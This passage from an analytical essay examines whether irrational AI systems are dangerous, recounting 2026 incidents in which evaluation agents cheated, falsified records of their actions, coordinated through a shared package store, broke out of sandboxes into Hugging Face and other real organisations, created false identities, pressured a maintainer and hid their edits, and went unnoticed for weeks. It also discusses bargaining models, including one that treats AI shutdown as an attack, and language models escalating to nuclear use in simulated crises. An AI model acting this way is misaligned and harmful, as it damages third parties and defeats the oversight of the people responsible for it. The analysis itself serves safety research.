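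Premise 2 fits such agents badly because it treats irrationality as a general weakness. The agents of 2026 had the kind of mixture of skill and serious flaws that Krueger had considered more realistic than grey goo, though they did not outcompete humanity.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to get a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it broke in. The instructions warned that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. It kept each agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no direct internet access.

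Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that many of their tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them did so. About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

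Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer.

Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to get past it. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, to falsify the records of their own actions, and to find out how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details for Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. By the following afternoon about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97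 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, but the researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They found nothing that helped them fool the scorer. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the agents stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and had gained wide control of it by 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

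### Skill and bad judgement in the same agents

The agents on the message board organised themselves well. They assigned work, set up mailboxes, and adopted cryptographic signatures after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Yet one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another concluded from very little data that the agents' machines restarted on a regular schedule, and told the others to prepare for a restart that did not come when predicted.

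The false belief about the scorer also led agents to damage their own chances. Agents that had seen the shortcut flag thought the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next, and some agreed to wreck their own runs in experiments that might help the others. One agent, which had a very large budget left, hesitated and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Its reasoning was sound given its belief, but it could have passed by submitting the flag.

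Their scruples were just as inconsistent. One agent asked the board whether it could e-mail a researcher, through a computer the agents had already broken into, to request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first obeyed. Many agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and one gave its reasons for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried.

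Wijk and colleagues had similar problems with the AI agents they used to read the evidence. They had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a graph, and another invented differences between two datasets. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, so the report may describe the attackers too favourably or exaggerate how well they worked together. Still, the investigators could not have finished in the time available without this help.

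### The breaches by Claude models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results of a search that the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. These six runs affected three organisations. In each case, the agent was asked to find a flag on a fictional company's network and was told that everything was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

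Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in its test shared its name with a real website. When the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and attacked that instead. It took login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the agent's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real, but it never stopped for that reason.

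Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. To do this, it opened accounts under false pretences and tried to raise money for a phone number. Early in the run it wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malicious code. The agent collected that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems.

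The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the right one, and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and ended the attack on its own. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

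### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

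In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. An agent also sent files to strangers in the hope that they or their AI tools would run them, and one recipient opened the code in an isolated environment as a precaution. Other agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

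AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person being careful. It cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. In some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had all the information they needed.

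### What kind of fault it was

We can distinguish a false belief from a bad aim by looking at what an agent does after it learns the truth. Anthropic's internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real, so its main fault was a false belief, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Opus 4.7 also learned that its target was real, but it continued. Anthropic says the model took the real company to be part of the challenge, but also reports that the model gave that reason in only two of the four runs.

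Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It had poor grounds for believing it was in a simulation, since a correct date is no evidence of one, and it never reconsidered, even when unfamiliar machines started to install its package. But it had first reached the right answer and then argued itself into one that allowed it to continue. This could be an honest mistake, encouraged by instructions that did say it was offline, or it could be an excuse, and its written reasoning alone is not enough to tell which. Anthropic considers the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

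The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a false belief about the scorer but understood the limits of their task. If someone had told them that nobody would check their methods, they would have had much less reason to attack the company, but they would probably still have cheated. OpenAI traces the cheating to training. It found cases in which an agent was rewarded for copying a hidden answer or for taking control of its test machine to complete a task, and such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, while a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both can be true, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without aiming to do damage.

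Most people would consider it absurd to break into a company for a test score. Such disproportionate means are better evidence of misalignment than of irrationality, because an absurd goal is not in itself irrational. But the attack was a poor bet even by the agents' own goals. Many had no clear idea how it would help, and some thought that Hugging Face might be hosting their target programs, though Wijk and colleagues could find no good reason to think so.

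Erratic behaviour explains little of the Hugging Face case. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack. These were similar agents making the same choice in the same situation. AISI found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This looks more erratic, but the runs did not repeat the same task under the same conditions. They used two different challenges, some had faulty instructions, and some agents came across what others had left online.

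Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. Without those answers, it is hard to say how far the agents' aims differed from those of their designers.

### How rare the behaviour was

Agents took no such action in the great majority of runs. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, including all 44 runs of the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, at most 6 per cent used the message board and at most 3.5 per cent attacked Hugging Face.

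These averages depend heavily on the mixture of tasks. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board. A tester who used short, solvable tasks might have seen nothing wrong and concluded that the model was safe. Anthropic does not give the figure that would be most useful in its case, which is how often the agent broke in during runs where it could reach real systems but not its proper target.

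The usual safeguards would probably have made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Both companies are describing their own products, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary, but their claims are consistent with the earlier point that ordinary engineering can make an unreliable system much safer.

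### How long people took to notice

Premise 3 assumes that people will notice lesser harm and stop it. AISI comes closest to doing this. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

OpenAI had many more chances to intervene. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July, although its security leaders still did not understand the significance of the message board. Agents got out again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging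 Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. Knight Capital's staff had similarly repaired one fault in 2011 without asking what else could go wrong.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. It reported the attack to the police before anyone knew whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI connected it to its own models. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The earliest of those incidents dated from April.

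In the formula for a plan's eventual success, d is the chance that a failure ends the scheme. These cases suggest that d can be low even when security specialists are running the test, since nobody stopped any of the six Claude runs while it was under way. Six runs are too few for a good estimate, because even if each had a 39 per cent chance of being stopped, all six would still go unstopped about one time in twenty. However, the record includes only incidents that were eventually discovered, which biases it towards making d look higher than it is.

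### What the cases mean for the claim

Critics of the claim can say that bad judgement did not stop these agents from carrying out long, difficult and harmful projects. In the Hugging Face case it made the harm worse, since agents that understood the scorer better could have cheated quietly inside their own test. The case also weakens Carlsmith's suggestion that if a system is not seeking power, the power it already has will limit the harm it does. These agents started with a sandbox and a store of software packages, and they acquired administrator-level access at another company because they thought it might help them pass a test.

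Defenders of the claim that very irrational systems can be ignored can reply that these agents do not test it, because they were highly competent and only somewhat irrational. This is largely fair. Most of the agents' steps worked, they corrected many of their own mistakes, and some of their false beliefs were reasonable given what they had read. But if an agent can refuse to believe a correct calendar, or ruin its own run because of a check that does not exist, and still not count as very irrational, then the claim covers few systems that anyone would bother to deploy. People could safely ignore those few but would still have to worry about nearly all the others.

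The second defence is that the harm was small, which is true. Some of what the agents did is the kind of conduct California's law lists, but they mostly took login details and data. Nothing in the three accounts comes close to the law's thresholds for casualties or damage, let alone the threshold for a global catastrophe.

If the claim is read narrowly, as being about takeover, the incidents are some evidence for its defenders. The agents had several of the skills needed for a takeover, including hacking and large-scale cooperation, but used them to get a better score. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to evade automated checks and very rarely wrote about hiding from people. They cannot rule out stronger cases, because they relied on one of the two models involved in the attack to search the transcripts. If an agent of this kind did want lasting control, it would be a capable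 system with a bad goal, which takeover researchers already study.

On the broader reading, it matters why the harm stayed small. The agents' poor judgement did not limit it, and in most cases neither did any restraint on their part. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name matched one that a test designer had made up, so the consequences depended on what that company happened to do.

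## Irrational parties in bargaining and military crises

Hugging Face did not have to negotiate with the agents that broke into its servers, because it could shut them out. When neither side can stop the other, both rely on threats and agreements, which restrain a party only if it responds to consequences. A threat of retaliation does not deter an opponent that ignores its own losses. Irrationality can therefore make a party more dangerous in such a conflict, whereas under Premise 2 it is only a weakness.

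### A bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars keep happening when they are so destructive. He argued that two rational states nearly always have some settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

For example, two countries dispute a province worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. A country that goes to war can therefore expect

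0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

Both countries do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 30, so they can agree on anything between 30–70 and 70–30.

A badly founded belief can remove this range. If the first country thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it expects 75 from a war. The second country still expects 30, so together they want at least 105 from a province worth 100. Milder overconfidence only narrows the range. At 80 per cent, the first country wants at least 60, which its opponent would still give up to avoid a war. With these costs, the range disappears when the two countries' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent.

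Ignoring the costs of war narrows the range of possible settlements but does not by itself eliminate it. If the first country judges its chances correctly but ignores its costs, it insists on at least 50, and every split from 50–50 to 70–30 is still possible. If both countries ignore their costs, only the even split is left, and any overconfidence on either side rules that out too.

Errors can also favour peace. A country that puts its chance of winning at 20 per cent expects to gain nothing from a war and would accept almost any offer. But an erratic country's peaceful weeks do not make up for its overconfident ones, because a single overconfident week can end a settlement. If a country reassesses its chances every week, and each time has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming 95 per cent sure of victory, an even split has only about a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year.

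Fearon's explanations for war do not require anyone to be irrational. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to exaggerate both. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Irrationality can make this second problem worse, because a party whose preferences shift without reason can't be relied on to keep its promises.

### Trading with AI systems

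*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model to people and AI systems with broadly human capabilities, and argues that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely between them. People struggle to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. People who cannot interpret a system may also be unable to tell whether it is bluffing or mistaken.

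Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal remedy. They start with a game between humans and misaligned AI systems, in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, so switching off or retraining an AI system counts as one. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Only the order of these payoffs matters. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

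Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because systems in this position already expect people to shut them down. They suggest giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time and use that time for its own goals. In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

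Giving AI systems rights that let them trade can make peace the better choice only for systems that weigh costs and benefits. Salib and Goldstein say the rights can have the desired effect if AI systems behave rationally, following incentives as they relate to their goals. A system must want something that it can buy, and must prefer many small gains later to one large gain now. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if a system values each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades has a total payoff of only 3,000, and no number of them will make peace the better choice. Such a system may be impatient without being irrational, but a system that loses track of its long-term plans could make the same choice.

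People's doubts about an AI system's rationality can be as harmful as actual irrationality. Once the rights exist, the game has two stable outcomes, lasting trade and mutual attack, and each side does best by matching the other. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to humans, they should attack first only if they think an AI attack is more likely than not, but if it is worth 5,100, a 10 per cent chance is enough. A rational government might therefore start the conflict because it suspected that the AI system was irrational. Salib and Goldstein accept that such doubts make cooperation harder to reach. They argue that the law could help by showing that humans intend to cooperate, although that requires the AI system to interpret the signal correctly.

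### The advantage of seeming irrational

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that a party can gain by appearing unpredictable or even irrational, because its opponent may then back down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) compares this with the "madman theory" associated with President Nixon.

In the dispute over the province, for example, if the first country convinces the second that it puts its own chance of victory at 85 per cent, the second will conclude that the first would fight rather than accept less than 65. A rational opponent would give way, because keeping 35 in peace is better than expecting 30 from a war. The first country then gets 65 instead of an even split, whether it is pretending or sincerely deluded. The tactic fails if its apparent confidence goes above 90 per cent, or if both countries try it at once.

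Apparent irrationality is therefore poor evidence that a party is weak. An AI system that makes wild demands in a negotiation might be confused about everything, but it might also be bluffing, or be wrong about its chances in a way that happens to improve its position.

### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 turns of one day each. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and another model summarised the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. The instructions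 told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even without an initial conflict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues describe the escalations as sudden and hard to predict, which sounds erratic, but the models also gave reasons for their choices, some based on deterrence or the benefits of striking first. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results, and that the study is not strong evidence of how such agents would generally act.

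Payne tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a leader chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace it with a more extreme one, and only that leader would know it was an accident.

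At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Sixteen games reached strategic nuclear threats, meaning threats of an all-out strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. The models never used any of the eight options for conceding, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

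### Erratic behaviour or consistent reasoning

These results are evidence about irrationality only if the models escalated erratically or against their own aims. Much of the escalation in Payne's games was a sensible way to win them. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Casualties were not part of the victory conditions. A model that used nuclear weapons under these rules may have had an appalling goal without being irrational.

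At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, but it never chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four of them against other models. When there was a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight games. A last-minute gamble can be rational for a player that is about to lose anyway.

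Gemini came closest to being erratic, since its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It claimed to be doing this on purpose, writing in one game that "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne doubts this self-description. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so a model could have been acting the part. But Payne found that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. If unpredictability was a strategy, it did not work very well, since Gemini won four of its 12 games against other models, fewer than either rival.

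Cases where a model's choice went against its own assessment are better evidence of irrationality. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then made a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and lost. GPT-5.2 erred in the other direction, and in games without a deadline it often recognised that its opponent was exploiting its restraint but did not change course. Payne suspects that its training had given it a preference for avoiding escalation. If so, it was pursuing a different goal rather than failing at the one the game set. When it played against itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon.

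Payne acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice. His study also cannot measure how erratic the models were, which would require replaying the same crisis many times. He considers 21 games enough to identify the main patterns but too few for statistical confidence in every result. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2.

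### Whether such a system would ever be in command

Defenders of the claim can reply that a very erratic system would never get this far. A government that saw a model contradict itself every day would not let it command anything, and a system that could not carry out a plan would be unlikely to gain enough power to bargain. Salib and Goldstein support this reply when they argue that serious conflict with humans requires an AI system that can anticipate other parties' decisions, and that a system without this ability would not foresee that people might switch it off. They also set aside systems that people can reliably control, however much those systems' interests conflict with human ones.

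This is a good reply for systems that are confused about everything, but it is less convincing for a system whose judgement is bad only in certain conditions. A tester who watched GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have judged it the most cautious of the three models, and might have recommended it for a post where deadlines are common.

A system can also influence a decision without being in command. Payne writes that no one proposes that large language models should make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI systems to play a growing part in choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials with too much information to absorb may come to rely on a model's advice and follow it with little thought, which would in effect leave the model in charge. In the 1983 false alarm, by contrast, the officer on duty doubted the warning.

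The other reply is that behaviour in a game may not carry over to real decisions. Payne's countries were fictional and his rules rewarded territory, so a model could have treated the crisis as a strategy game or a story about the Cold War. Human players also take more risks in a game than they would in a real crisis, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result. Payne cites work by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive, even though neither group faced real consequences. A more realistic test would make a model an adviser to human officers in an exercise and record how often they followed its bad recommendations.
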